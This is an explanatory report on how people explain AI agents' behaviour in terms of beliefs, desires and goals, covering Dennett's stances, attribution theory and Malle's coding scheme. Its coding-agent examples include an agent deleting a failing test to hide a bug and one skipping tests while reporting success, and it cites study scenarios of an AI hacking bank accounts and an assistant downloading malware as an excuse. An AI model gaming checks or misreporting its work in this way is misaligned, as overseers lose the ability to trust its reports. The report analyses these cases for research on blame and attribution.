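# Explaining the behavior of AI agents by beliefs, desires and goals

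## What is folk-psychological explanation, and why apply it to AI agents?

Folk psychology is the everyday framework that explains behavior by beliefs, desires, intentions and other mental states. People constantly apply it to one another, mostly without noticing, and also to animals and machines. Now that robots and software agents choose many of their own actions, researchers study whether people explain these systems in the same way, and whether the systems should explain themselves that way too.

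Suppose a hospital delivery robot carries medication from the pharmacy to a ward, nearly always along the same corridor. One afternoon it takes a longer route instead, and a nurse waiting for the delivery asks why. A colleague answers, "It thought the corridor was blocked," while a technician answers, "Its planner raised the cost of that path."

Both answers can be true of the same event. Suppose the robot's route planner gives every stretch of the building a weight and picks the route with the lowest total. The usual corridor has a weight of 40 and the detour 70. When the laser scanner detects something large in the corridor, the planner raises the corridor's weight to 200, so it picks the detour. The technician is describing this calculation, while the colleague is describing what the robot took to be true.

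The two answers are useful for different things, though. The colleague's answer is about what the robot thought, which could be mistaken, so a nurse who hears it may go and look, and perhaps find a linen cart to push aside. The colleague also assumes that the robot was trying to reach the ward. The technician's answer is about how much weight the robot's settings give one cart, which a nurse can do very little about.

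### Belief, desire and intention

Folk psychology is also called commonsense psychology or belief-desire psychology, among other names (*Folk Psychology as a Theory*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997). Psychologists mostly prefer "theory of mind". In an everyday example from Wellman's *Theory of Mind* (2024), an onlooker who sees a woman searching through her purse supposes that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and that she thinks it is in there.

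Philosophers use "belief" to mean the attitude of taking something to be true. A belief need not be conscious or important. For example, most people believe they have heads even when they aren't thinking about it. A desire is the attitude of wanting something to be the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) distinguishes the two by whether a mismatch with the world makes the attitude an error. Believing that a corridor is blocked when it is clear is an error, but wanting medication to arrive on time is not, even if it arrives late.

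Neither a belief nor a desire explains much by itself. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Sydney, who walked to the fridge because she wanted a beer and thought there was one in it. Such explanations rely on the general rule that someone who wants an outcome, and believes that an action will bring it about, will tend to form an intention to act unless they have a stronger conflicting desire.

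An intention is more settled than a desire. Malle and Knobe (2001), in *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, begin with the example of Brian, who talks to his friends and writes in his diary about marrying Lisa, while Lisa wonders how serious he is. According to Hoffman's (2003) summary of their theory, observers see desires as leading to intentions, which lead to action. Bratman (1987) treats intentions as parts of partial plans, which organize what a person does over time.

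Observers have to infer beliefs and desires together, which makes the method less reliable than it feels. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett points out that a man's standing under a tree is evidence that he believes it is raining only if he wants to stay dry. The robot's detour is ambiguous in the same way. If the robot's only goal is a quick delivery, the detour suggests that it registered the corridor as blocked. If it also aims to keep clear of patients on trolleys, it may have registered the corridor as open and avoided it anyway.

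When people explain a machine in these terms, they anthropomorphize it, or attribute human characteristics to something that is not human. People often use the word as a criticism, but this report uses it without judging whether the attribution is warranted. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, propose that three things affect how readily people anthropomorphize: how easily knowledge about humans comes to mind and seems to apply, how much they want to understand the agent's behavior (as a nurse does when a delivery is late), and how much they want company.

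### Three kinds of agent

"AI agent" covers systems that arrive at their actions in very different ways, and three kinds matter most for what follows.

A BDI agent is a program with explicit data structures for beliefs, desires (its goals) and intentions (the plans it has adopted). It updates its stored beliefs from its sensors, selects a goal, and searches a library of plans for one whose conditions fit those beliefs. It carries out the plan step by step until the plan succeeds or a new belief rules it out. The design draws heavily on Bratman's account of intention.

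A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trying actions and receiving a number, the reward, after each one. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that maps sensor readings to an action or to a probability for each possible action, so that the total reward tends to rise. The policy can be trained without anyone writing a belief or a goal into it.

A language-model agent uses a large language model, a network trained on text to predict what comes next, to carry out a task with many steps. Software gives the model instructions and a record of events so far. The model then writes text, which may include a call to a tool such as a search engine or a navigation program. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the record, and repeats the cycle.

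Any of these could replace the simple route planner in the hospital, and "it thought the corridor was blocked" would refer to something different in each. In a BDI robot, an engineer could look up the entry in the belief store. In a reinforcement-learning robot, there might be only a network whose output changes when something bulky appears in the scan. A language-model robot might write "the corridor is blocked" before it calls the navigation tool, but finding out whether that sentence affected the choice would take further work.

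### Dennett's three stances

Dennett gives the best-known reason for using one vocabulary for systems whose inner workings differ this much. He asks how a person might predict the moves of a chess-playing computer, and describes three strategies, which he calls stances.

Someone who takes the physical stance predicts the machine's behavior from its physical state and the laws of nature. In principle, they could trace the energy of each keystroke through the computer until it prints a move. In practice there are far too many variables, so people reserve this stance for breakdowns, such as predicting that nothing will happen because the machine is not plugged in.

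The design stance relies on knowing what the parts are for. A person who knows the program can work out the computer's move by following the instructions, provided nothing malfunctions. The parts may be as small as transistors and switches, or as large as routines that generate strategies and test their consequences.

Dennett writes that by 1971 the best chess computers had become too complex for even their designers to predict in this way. An opponent's best hope was to take what he calls the intentional stance and treat the machine as a rational agent. The opponent assumes the computer has certain goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defense) and considers the rules, the position on the board, and the information the computer has, including any misinformation. The opponent then works out the most rational move and expects the computer to make it. This prediction assumes that the machine is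 working as designed and that the design is good. If the program has a blind spot, the prediction will fail, and the intentional stance offers no way to anticipate this.

Dennett regards the choice of stance as practical. One person can, without inconsistency, take the intentional stance toward the computer when playing against it, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it. Similarly, in the hospital, the colleague took the intentional stance toward the robot and the technician took the design stance. If a wheel had jammed, someone would have needed the physical stance.

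In this first version of the intentional stance, Dennett claims only that people can explain and predict the behavior of some systems by ascribing beliefs and desires to them, sometimes when no other method is manageable. He does not claim that the systems really have those states. One may call what the computer has "beliefs or belief-analogues or information complexes or Intentional whatnots", he writes, and the predictions are the same.

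He also limits what an observer assumes by ascribing beliefs. He imagines a planet of unfamiliar creatures that evolved by natural selection, and grants that ascribing beliefs to them is a sort of anthropomorphizing. But he calls it "conceptually innocent", because the observer assumes only rationality, perception and action, and no human pleasures, foibles or outlook. By that standard, a nurse may say that the robot took the corridor to be blocked, but the stance gives no basis for adding that it was being considerate or had lost patience.

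This modesty limits what intentional explanation can tell us about a system's design. Dennett offers to bet that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians for seven times five, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five. The bet would be just as safe with any Martians able to hold a conversation, since it assumes only that the respondents can get the answer right and want to. Its success therefore tells us nothing about how a mathematician's brain is designed. Similarly, a nurse who learns to predict the robot's detours has not found out whether it runs on a table of costs or a trained network. Dennett accepts this limit and calls intentional theory "vacuous as psychology", because it presupposes the rationality that psychology has to explain. He describes such talk as a loan of intelligence, which the theorist must eventually repay by explaining the design.

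Dennett also addresses a suspicion, which he associates with the behaviorist B. F. Skinner, that explanations of this type fit the data too easily. If the robot avoids an empty corridor, an observer can say it must have detected something, and if it runs into the cart, that it must have missed it. Dennett agrees that people revise their guesses about what an agent knows or wants before they doubt its rationality. But as the exceptions pile up, prediction becomes cumbersome, and the observer returns to the design stance. This seems a fair defense of the intentional stance as a way of predicting behavior, but a weaker defense of any single explanation after the fact, since one adjustment is usually enough to make it fit.

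Philosophers also disagree about whether mental states such as beliefs are real, even in humans. Realists such as Jerry Fodor hold that beliefs are representations in the mind that cause behavior. Eliminativists such as Paul Churchland expect neuroscientists to abandon the concept of belief as their field matures, as chemists abandoned phlogiston. Dennett's later position lies between these views and goes further than his 1971 paper. He holds that beliefs are real in roughly the way the equator is. There is no physical line on the ground, but it can still be true that a country lies on the equator. On this view, having a belief means behaving in a complex pattern that the ascription captures, and Dennett accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated chess machine would therefore have beliefs. For a realist like Fodor, the same machine would have beliefs only if it contained the right sort of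 representation in the right role. Language models might meet that condition more easily than older machines did.

### Heider and Simmel's film

People often seem to take the intentional stance without deciding to, although Dennett describes it as a strategy that a person decides to adopt. The classic evidence is a film about two and a half minutes long, described in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944). Heider and Simmel cut a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc out of cardboard and filmed them frame by frame moving around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. The shapes have no faces and make no sound. The large triangle repeatedly strikes the small one, follows the disc around inside the rectangle, and breaks the rectangle's walls after the other two have left.

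In the first experiment, 34 undergraduate women watched the film twice and were told only to write down what happened. One described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, though even she called the triangle "he" toward the end. The other 33 described animate beings, mostly people but birds in two cases, and 19 told a connected story. Heider and Simmel also used words like "fight" and "chase" in their plot summary, because a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated and hard to follow. Dennett makes much the same practical case for the intentional stance.

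A second group of 36 women were told to see the shapes as persons, so their answers are not evidence that people do this spontaneously. But nearly all of them inferred the same character from a few movements. When asked what kind of person the large triangle was, 35 of the 36 used words such as aggressive, mean or bully.

The samples were small and narrow, and the film's makers arranged its movements with care. A person watching a real robot may get fewer cues, or different ones. Still, the basic effect has lasted. *Perception in dynamic scenes* (2019), a later study of such animations, reports that observers of the original film "almost inevitably" see rational agents with intentions, desires and beliefs.

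This does not mean the women thought the cardboard had a mind. *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior* (Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke, 2017) illustrates the point with a Donald Duck cartoon. Viewers understand that Donald is angry with the chipmunks who are after his pancakes, even though they do not believe he exists.

### Three separate questions

Writing on this subject often conflates three questions: how people explain agents, how agents should explain themselves, and whether agents have the mental states used in those explanations. Psychologists can answer the first by showing people a robot and recording what they say. The second is a design question, and a good answer produces explanations that help their audience without misleading it. Deciding whether an agent has beliefs requires both a theory of belief and an examination of how the agent works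 internally.

The case for explaining AI agents by beliefs, desires and goals often begins with what users expect. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, cites Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle for the view that, because people assign human-like traits to artificial agents, they will expect explanations in the framework they use for human behavior. Miller adds that the experts who build a system are poorly placed to judge which explanations are useful to lay users, and recommends starting from research on how people explain things to each other. This is a reasonable starting point, but users' expectations alone do not justify giving them such explanations. One also has to show that users who get the explanation they expect are better off and do not come away with false beliefs about the machine.

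In the hospital example, the answers can differ. If every nurse on the ward said that the robot "thought" the corridor was blocked, that would be a fact about how nurses explain the robot's behavior. Even if philosophers agreed that the robot has no beliefs, "it thought the corridor was blocked" might still be the best thing to tell the nurse, who would then know to move the cart. And if the robot had turned away because the hospital closes that corridor to robots during visiting hours, the colleague's answer would be wrong on any theory of belief.

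## What does classical attribution theory say about AI failures?

When a delivery robot arrives late or a coding agent returns broken software, people want to know what was at fault. Since the 1950s psychologists have studied how people answer such questions about one another, and their theories are called attribution theory. Malle (2003) points out in *Attributions as Behavior Explanations* that "attribution" has two meanings. People may infer a trait from behavior ("this agent is careless") or assign behavior to a cause ("it failed because the server was down"). The classical theories deal with both, and a user can do one without the other.

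### From an act to a trait

Fritz Heider, who helped make the film of the moving triangles, laid the groundwork for attribution theory in *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations* (1958). He distinguished personal causality, in which someone produces an effect intentionally, from impersonal causality, in which the effect is unintended. A sign of personal causality is that the end stays fixed while the means change. A woman who wants to open a stuck window will push it, then fetch a knife, then call a neighbor, whereas a stone that rolls into a fence stops. A coding agent that tries one repair after another until the tests pass behaves more like the woman than the stone, whether or not it has intentions.

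Heider also listed the causes that people consider when someone succeeds or fails, which Böhm and Pfister's *How people explain their own and others' behavior* (2015) gives as ability, effort, task difficulty and luck. Ability and effort belong to the person, while task difficulty and luck belong to the situation. Later theorists worked mostly with this division between person and situation, which is easy to confuse with Heider's division between personal and impersonal causality. A sneeze comes from the person, but its causality is impersonal because the person doesn't intend it.

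Edward Jones and Keith Davis (1965) asked when an observer can infer a lasting trait from a single act. In their account, the observer assumes that the actor foresaw the act's effects and was able to produce them, infers from those effects what the actor intended, and then infers a disposition from the intention. The inference is stronger if the actor had a free choice, if the act had effects that the alternatives lacked, and if most people would not have wanted those effects.

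Suppose a coding agent deletes a failing test when it could have fixed the program. Either action would clear the error message, but only the deletion leaves the bug in place, which few users want. An observer may conclude that the agent meant to hide the bug and is therefore dishonest. But if the instructions told the agent to clear out old tests, the deletion reveals little about the agent. The inference also fails if nothing in the agent's processing registered that the test had detected a real bug. Jones and Davis could assume that most adults foresee such effects of their actions, but a user can't assume this of a coding agent.

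### Kelley's model and a failed coding task

Harold Kelley (1967) considered an observer who has seen more than one event and looks for a factor that is present when the behavior occurs and absent when it doesn't. The observer uses three kinds of information. Consensus is high if others behave the same way in the same situation. Distinctiveness is high if the actor behaves this way only in this situation. Consistency is high if the actor behaves this way whenever the situation recurs.

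Suppose a team asks a coding agent to fix a time-zone bug in a booking system, and the tests still fail. The team then gives the same bug to ten other models, gives the agent twenty other tasks, and has the agent attempt the original bug ten times in all. The invented results below lead to four different conclusions.

| Other models that fail this task | Other tasks this agent fails | Attempts at this task that fail | Where the cause lies |
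|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 16 of 20 | 10 of 10 | The agent |
| 9 of 10 | 2 of 20 | 10 of 10 | The task |
| 1 of 10 | 2 of 20 | 1 of 10 | The circumstances of one attempt |
| 1 of 10 | 2 of 20 | 10 of 10 | This agent combined with this task |

If other models fix the bug while the agent fails at nearly everything, the failure goes away with a different agent but not with a different task, so the cause lies in the agent. If nearly every model fails and the agent does well on other tasks, the team should inspect this task, since its tests may check for something missing from the instructions. One failure in ten attempts suggests a temporary problem, such as a package server that went down for a minute. If the agent always fails to fix this bug but handles other work, while other models fix the bug easily, it probably has a weakness with time zones that the other twenty tasks did not expose.

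Kelley's method suits software in one respect, because a team can rerun an agent from the same starting point, which nobody can do with a colleague. But two of his three measures, consistency and consensus, are harder to interpret for agents than for people. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so an agent may fail one attempt in ten with no change in its surroundings. Under Kelley's scheme, the team would attribute that failure to circumstances, although the variation comes from inside the agent. Consensus is weaker evidence because models trained on much the same text can share a mistake, so the team learns less about the task from nine failing models than from nine failing programmers with separate educations.

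Ordinary users rarely collect such figures. Even when judging people, they use consensus information least of the three kinds, according to Simply Psychology's *Attribution Theory*. With AI, they may go further and think worse of other systems because of what one did. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) described an assistant that deliberately downloaded malicious software as an excuse for falling behind at work. In its second experiment, with 684 participants, this made people expect worse conduct from AIs in general when the assistant was an AI, but the same act by a human assistant did not affect their view of humans in general. An earlier experiment with about 720 participants did not find this difference, but it asked them only about the narrower groups of chatbot assistants or human personal assistants.

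Manoli and colleagues also describe 13 experiments by Longoni and others, with more than 3,000 people, on mistakes in government welfare programs. Participants generalized from one AI's failure to other AIs more than from one human's failure to other humans. In Kelley's terms, they seem to treat "AI" as a single actor. If so, hearing that nine other models failed on the time-zone bug might lower their opinion of the agent, when it should lead them to attribute the failure to the task.

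Failures are even harder to attribute in long tasks, because the user sees the result many steps after the mistake. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, had 26 people play six rounds of a naval battle game. Every minute, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to send on the attack and another how many to keep for defense. Players often failed to identify the decisions that had lost them the game, and tended to blame one of the advisers. Even players who compared rounds carefully, as Kelley describes, could not have separated the effects of adviser quality and game difficulty, because the poorly trained advisers appeared only in the easy games.

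### Weiner's predictions for each verdict

From 1971 on, Bernard Weiner developed a theory of how the cause people assign to an outcome affects what they expect, feel and do. He sorted causes by locus (inside or outside the actor), stability (whether the cause will still be there next time) and controllability (whether someone could have changed it at will). Ability and effort are both internal, but people generally see ability as stable and uncontrollable, and effort as changeable and controllable. In an example from AURA Lab's *attribution theory*, a student who blames a failed exam on low ability expects to fail again and disengages, while one who blames too little studying tries harder. Observers make the same distinction, and tend to pity and help a student who worked hard and failed but to be annoyed with one who failed after going out partying.

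Weiner's theory therefore predicts that whether the team uses the coding agent again will depend on how stable the cause of the failure is, and whether they get angry and blame the agent will depend on how controllable the cause is. If the agent lacks the ability, they would not get very angry or blame it much, but they would also rarely use it again. If the task was impossible, they would keep the agent for other work, rewrite the task, and direct any anger at whoever wrote it. After a server outage, they would just run the agent again. If the agent is weak only with time zones, they would send those bugs to another model without much resentment.

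Kelley's figures don't distinguish lack of effort from lack of ability. An agent that edits a single line, skips the tests and reports success may fail in the same pattern as an agent that can't write working code. But skipping the tests looks to a user like lack of effort, which Weiner predicts will lead to anger and blame. He would also expect the user to try again, perhaps with sterner instructions, because effort can change from one attempt to the next. If the agent skips the tests every time, the user may start to see the lack of effort as permanent.

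Van der Woerdt and Haselager (2019) tested this distinction between ability and effort in *When robots appear to have a mind*. They showed 63 people seven short videos of a small humanoid robot, the NAO, failing at tasks. In one task, the robot had to put a toy giraffe in a box. Half the participants saw it lose its grip and drop the giraffe, which was meant to look like a lack of ability. The others saw it grasp the giraffe properly and then throw it away, which was meant to look like a lack of effort.

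On scales from 1 to 5, the "lack of effort" videos raised ratings of the robot's agency (its control over what it did) from 2.12 to 2.80. Blame rose from 1.55 to 2.04 and disappointment from 1.18 to 1.53. Anger, pity, willingness to help, and willingness to let the robot try again hardly differed, with the last averaging about 3.6 in both groups. These results give some support to the part of Weiner's theory about blame, but not to the part about anger and renewed use.

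Even the evidence about blame is weak. When the researchers controlled for how predictable the robot seemed, the difference in blame disappeared, so participants may have been reacting to how surprising the robot was. On most of the scales, about a third of the answers were "not at all". It is also doubtful that the videos showed lack of effort. Throwing a giraffe across a table takes at least as much effort as dropping it in a box, and some viewers may have thought the robot intended to do something else with the giraffe.

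### Do people blame the machine's character?

People often infer a disposition even when they know the situation left the actor no choice. Psychologists call this correspondence bias, or the fundamental attribution error. In a study by Jones and Harris, a coin toss decided which side of an issue a writer had to defend, and readers still took the essay as evidence of the writer's own opinion.

Horstmann and Krämer, in *The fundamental attribution error in human-robot interaction*, looked for the same error with Pepper, a humanoid robot. In an online experiment, 394 people took a quiz of hard questions, such as how big grains of sand are. After every two answers, Pepper gave the participant feedback that was either flattering every time or harsh every time. The researchers told some participants that Pepper came up with the feedback itself, and the others that a programmer had fixed it in advance.

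Participants who believed the feedback was Pepper's own held the robot more responsible for it, but the average responsibility rating across all participants was only 1.73 out of 5. Harsh feedback still made Pepper seem much less sociable, and telling participants that a programmer had written it did not soften this judgment. Horstmann and Krämer take this as a sign of the fundamental attribution error.

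The participants' judgments can be read more charitably. The coin toss was external to the writer, and the same person would have written a different essay if it had landed the other way. Pepper's program, however, is part of Pepper. If the program makes the robot insult people, then the robot is disposed to insult people, and a participant who rates it as cold has not obviously made a mistake. It would be a mistake to also attribute contempt to it. The experiment shows that participants judged responsibility and likability separately, which is more sensible than the name of the bias suggests.

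### Dividing fault among user, AI and developer

Attribution theorists also describe a self-serving bias, in which people take credit for success and blame others for failure. Several early experiments found this bias when people worked with machines. Van der Woerdt and Haselager recount that people playing collaborative games with a computer blamed it when they lost and took the credit when they won. In Kim and Hinds's *Who Should I Blame?* (2006), people shifted blame for errors onto a robot when it was highly autonomous, but did not give it more credit for successes.

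Autonomy has the same effect on outside observers. In a study from NC State University, people usually blamed the robot when they learned that it was autonomous and that a human was only monitoring it. In experiments from *Hazardous machinery*, participants also assigned more agency and blame to a device in an accident when the text called it an "autonomous robot" rather than a "machine". They blamed the humans responsible for its safe operation about equally either way.

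A recent series of experiments seems to contradict the self-serving bias. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked people to imagine processing bank loans with either a colleague or an AI system. In the scenario, an audit found that the team had made a serious mistake but did not establish who had made it. Participants rated their own share of the responsibility from 0 (none) to 100 (all). In the first study, of 302 people, the average was 41 for those with a human partner and 48 for those with an AI partner. In a later study of 296 people, the averages were 48 and 59.

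Observers judging someone else's team also held the human employee more responsible when the partner was an AI. In a study of 602 people, they assigned the employee about 65 points of responsibility when the partner was an AI and a little over 50 when it was another employee. They also thought the AI had less autonomy than a human partner, and this belief statistically accounted for a little under half of the difference. It made no detectable difference whether the team had falsified customers' finances or only misnumbered some files.

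The self-serving bias may have been weaker because participants only imagined these mistakes and lost nothing, whereas the people playing games with a computer had really lost. The slider also forces a trade-off, since every point taken from the AI goes to the human. Participants could not use it to indicate that both were fully responsible, or that the AI's developer was.

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) avoided this by having people rate separately, from 0 to 100, how much of a cause each party was. In their story, an AI system hacks into bank accounts. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the user 82 and the AI 62. When the user had only asked the AI to make money and the AI chose to hack, they rated the user 51 and the AI 80. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made little further difference.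 When the researchers reversed the roles, so that the AI asked for money and the human decided to hack, the human's rating rose above 90 and the AI's fell below 30.

Another version of the scenario added a developer who had skipped security tests that might have revealed the danger. Participants gave the developer about the same causal rating as the AI. The user's rating fell, while the AI's barely changed. A further version split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user's causal rating then dropped from 51 to 25, even though the user's actions were the same. Naming more parts of the system in an account of a failure can therefore reduce the user's share of the blame.

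The loan and hacking results are consistent if people assign fault to whoever seemed to be in control, which is close to Weiner's idea of controllability. The loan audit left open who had made the mistake, and participants assumed that the AI had less freedom than its human partner. In the hacking story, participants read that the AI itself had chosen the illegal method. Coding agents often fall between these two cases because they choose their own methods within limits set by a user and a developer, so judgments of fault are likely to depend heavily on how someone describes the events.

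### An agent that fails while pursuing a goal

All these theories explain outcomes better than actions. Böhm and Pfister propose that people first classify what they are explaining and then look for a suitable kind of cause. On their account, people explain an outcome, such as a failed exam, by ability, effort, difficulty or luck, and an action, such as phoning a friend, by its goal. In their experiments, people's explanations followed these rules, and explanations that fit the rules came to mind faster and more often. Kelley's table helps to explain an outcome such as "the time-zone bug is still there". But if the agent deleted a test, which is an action, "because of something about the agent" barely explains why.

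Suppose two agents both delete the same test on every attempt and regularly delete tests in other projects, while other models leave the tests alone. Kelley's method places the cause in the agent in both cases. But one agent deletes tests because its project notes wrongly list the tested features as discontinued, while the other deletes anything that prevents a clean test report. The team can correct the notes in a few minutes. The second agent treats a clean report as the goal, so it needs different instructions or training, and nobody should trust its reports until then.

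The situation side of the scheme has a similar gap. Suppose an agent deletes a test because it has mistaken information that a feature was discontinued. "It deleted the test because the feature was discontinued" sounds like a situational explanation, but the feature still exists, so its discontinuation can't have caused the deletion. The cause was the agent's mistaken information, which is neither a trait of the agent nor a fact about the project. Malle's alternative to Kelley's model allows for such explanations because it includes what the agent believed and wanted.

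## How do people explain intentional action?

Malle calls his alternative the folk-conceptual theory of explanation. In his account, people first decide whether the agent acted on purpose, a question that Kelley's method leaves out. They usually do this without noticing, and then look for a kind of explanation that suits the answer.

Malle, Knobe and Nelson (2007), in *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior*, compare two explanations. Anne studied all night "because she wanted to do well", and Anne was nervous about her results "because she wanted to do well". The desire was Anne's reason for choosing to study. It also caused her nervousness, but she did not choose to be nervous and may not have known that the desire was the cause.

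### Four modes of explanation

People explain unintentional behavior with cause explanations, which name what brought the behavior about. For example, Anne yawns in a lecture, without any purpose, because she slept badly. Malle largely agrees with the older theorists about such explanations, and accepts that people can sort these causes into internal and external, or stable and unstable.

He distinguishes three modes of explaining intentional behavior. A reason explanation gives the beliefs, desires or valuings in light of which the agent acted. In an example from Knobe and Malle's *Self and Other in the Explanation of Behavior* (2002), Jessie punished her son because she thought he had broken the window. Saying instead that Jessie is a tyrant would give a causal history of her reasons, the background that led her to have them. Unlike the broken window, her own tyranny is hardly something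 she would have reasoned from in deciding to punish him.

An enabling factor explains how the agent managed to do what it intended. For example, Phoebe got all her work done because she drank a lot of coffee, but the coffee is not why she wanted to finish. Malle notes in *F.EX* (2000), his manual for classifying explanations, that enabling factor explanations answer the question "How was this possible?" and not really "Why?"

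The modes do not correspond to the older division between person and situation. Suppose a woman yelled at a man because he broke the window, or because it was hot outside. A classical attribution theorist would attribute both to the situation. Malle and colleagues count the broken window as a reason, since she had it in mind when she yelled, and the heat as a causal history, since it could have made her irritable without her considering it when she decided to yell. Causal histories can also lie in the person. Kim's laziness is a causal history of her not voting, as is her apolitical family.

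### Subjectivity and rationality

Anyone who offers a reason explanation makes two assumptions about the agent. The first, subjectivity, is that the agent was aware of the reason and acted on it. For example, it makes no sense to say that Anne invited Ben to dinner because he had helped her paint her room if she did not know he had helped.

Rationality is the assumption that the agent saw the reason as supporting the action. "Ben interrupted his mother because he was thinking about other things" does not meet this condition, because thinking about other things gave him no reason to interrupt. He did have a reason to interrupt if he was thinking about leaving and wanted to let her know.

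Neither assumption requires the agent's beliefs to be true. If robots have beliefs at all, a robot that avoids a corridor because it mistook a shadow for a cart has a reason in Malle's sense, while a cart that its scanner missed cannot be its reason for anything.

Speakers who give a causal history make neither assumption, so the agent comes across differently. Knobe and Malle compare three ways a woman might explain why she cleaned her desk. She could say that her parents always made her keep things organized, that she is compulsively neat, or that she thought a clean desk would help her study. She presents herself as having freely decided only when she mentions studying.

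### Beliefs, desires and valuings

A speaker who gives a reason also chooses its type. Besides beliefs and desires, the manual has a third type, valuings, which are likes and dislikes such as enjoying skiing.

The choice between citing a belief and citing a desire sometimes hardly matters, because a listener can infer one from the other. If Ian works long hours because he thinks it will get him a promotion, he presumably wants the promotion. But beliefs tend to carry details that desires leave out, such as the options an agent rejected or the consequences it expected. They also draw attention to the agent's thinking, whereas desires point to what the agent lacks. Malle and colleagues therefore hold that citing beliefs can make a person look more rational.

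The evidence comes from an earlier experiment in which people explained their own actions. On average, participants gave 0.8 beliefs and 0.5 desires, while those who were trying to appear rational gave 1.1 beliefs and 0.4 desires. The experiment shows how speakers try to look rational, but not whether listeners find them more rational. Mentioning a desire can also serve a social purpose. For example, "I just wanted to say hi" sounds modest.

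Speakers can also choose whether to include the mental verb when they explain an action by a belief. They can say that a woman turned on the sprinkler "because she thought the plants were dry" or "because the plants were dry". Both give the same hypothesis about why she did it, but a speaker who drops the verb vouches that the plants were dry, while one who keeps it leaves room for doubt. On the hospital ward, the nurse can infer that something is in the corridor from "because the corridor was blocked", but not from "because it thought the corridor was blocked". Verbs of wanting do not have this effect in English, where "to be on time" and "because I want to be on time" convey much the same attitude.

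The verb is not a reliable sign of doubt, however. When Malle and colleagues asked observers to make someone look good, the observers used the verb more often, even though dropping it would have endorsed the person's beliefs. They gave an average of 0.86 beliefs with the verb, compared with 0.39 from observers who had no such instruction. "She thought it was safe" can defend someone as well as express doubt, and a listener has to tell from the context which the speaker intends.

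### Coding the robot's detour

Researchers use Malle's manual to count these choices. The coder first asks whether the speaker saw the behavior as intentional. If not, the explanation is a cause explanation. If so, the coder asks whether the speaker is explaining only how the action succeeded or also why the agent intended it. If the speaker explains only how it succeeded, the explanation is an enabling factor. If the speaker also explains why the agent intended it, the explanation is a reason if the agent had its content in mind when forming the intention, and a causal history otherwise.

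Each explanation gets a three-digit code. For reasons, the first digit is 3 if the speaker used a mental verb and 4 if not. The second digit shows what the reason is about (1 for the agent, 2 for the situation, higher numbers for other people and combinations). The third is 1 for a desire, 2 for a belief and 3 for a valuing. Codes for causes start with 1, those for causal histories with 2 and those for enabling factors with 6, and their other digits show the kind of factor.

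Malle's manual covers human behavior, but a nurse might say things about the delivery robot's longer route that closely resemble the manual's examples.

| "It went the long way…" | Code | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| "because it thought the corridor was blocked" | 322 | Reason: belief about the situation, with the verb |
| "because the corridor was blocked" | 422 | Reason: belief about the situation, without the verb |
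| "to get to the ward on time" | 411 | Reason: desire about itself, without the verb |
| "because it likes the quiet route" | 323 | Reason: valuing of the situation, with the verb |
| "because it's a cautious robot" | 215 | Causal history: trait |
| "because it was trained to avoid crowds" | 256 | Causal history: something other people did to the agent |
| "because a porter held the fire door open" | 641 | Enabling factor: another person's behavior |
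| "because it didn't notice the turning" | 113 | Cause: perception or attention |

The code for training follows the manual's example of Anne, who was polite to the guests because "she was taught to". Anne did not reflect on her upbringing when she decided to be polite, and the robot presumably did not reflect on its training when it chose its route. But if a nurse says the same words and regards the detour as a kind of reflex, she is giving a cause explanation, and the coder should enter 156. The sentence also leaves out the robot's reason, so a listener cannot tell whether training gave the robot a goal of keeping away from people or only a tendency to turn when its scan is cluttered.

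A language-model robot might instead have the rule "avoid crowds" in its written instructions and consult that rule before choosing a route. "Because it has to avoid crowds" would then be a reason, but the manual is inconsistent about whether such a reason is a desire or a belief. Malle classifies "I had to" as a desire in one place, because it implies a wish to meet the obligation, and "I have to finish my paper" as a belief in another.

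Coders can also misclassify explanations that cite ignorance. "Because it didn't know the cart was on wheels" contains a mental verb, but the robot cannot have acted in light of something it did not know. The manual gives the parallel example of Anne, who slept until ten because she did not realize that her exam was in the morning, and classifies the explanation as a causal history (214).

Malle codes hunger as either a reason or a causal history, depending on the case, and a robot's low battery is similar. If Anne steals peaches because she is hungry, her hunger is a reason, because she wants to reduce it. If she invites Ben to lunch because she is hungry, her hunger is only a causal history, because it does not explain why she asked him. A low battery could be the robot's reason for taking the long route if that route passes a charging point, but only a causal history if the robot drives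 more cautiously when its power is low.

The technician's explanation, "its planner raised the cost of that path", has no real counterpart in explanations of human behavior. If the technician does not see the detour as intentional, a coder can treat the cost as an internal cause. Otherwise, the coder has to decide whether the robot had the cost "on its mind". In one sense it did, since it used the cost to choose its route, but Malle's test is about awareness and doesn't explain how to apply that idea to a number in a route planner.

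### Do people explain themselves differently from others?

Malle and colleagues used this coding scheme to test Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett's 1972 claim that actors (people explaining their own behavior) attribute their actions to the situation, while observers (people explaining someone else's) attribute the same actions to the actor's stable dispositions. Malle (2006) pooled 173 studies and found that the average difference between actors and observers ranged from about −0.02 to 0.10 standard deviations, which is close to zero, although textbooks present the claim as well established.

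The folk-conceptual theory makes three other predictions. Actors should give more reasons and fewer causal histories than observers do, because they usually know their reasons and like to appear as agents who choose. They should give more beliefs and fewer desires, because an observer can often guess what someone wants from general knowledge but not how the circumstances looked to that person. When actors give a belief, they should also leave out "I believe" more often, because a gardener, for example, simply thinks "the plants are dry".

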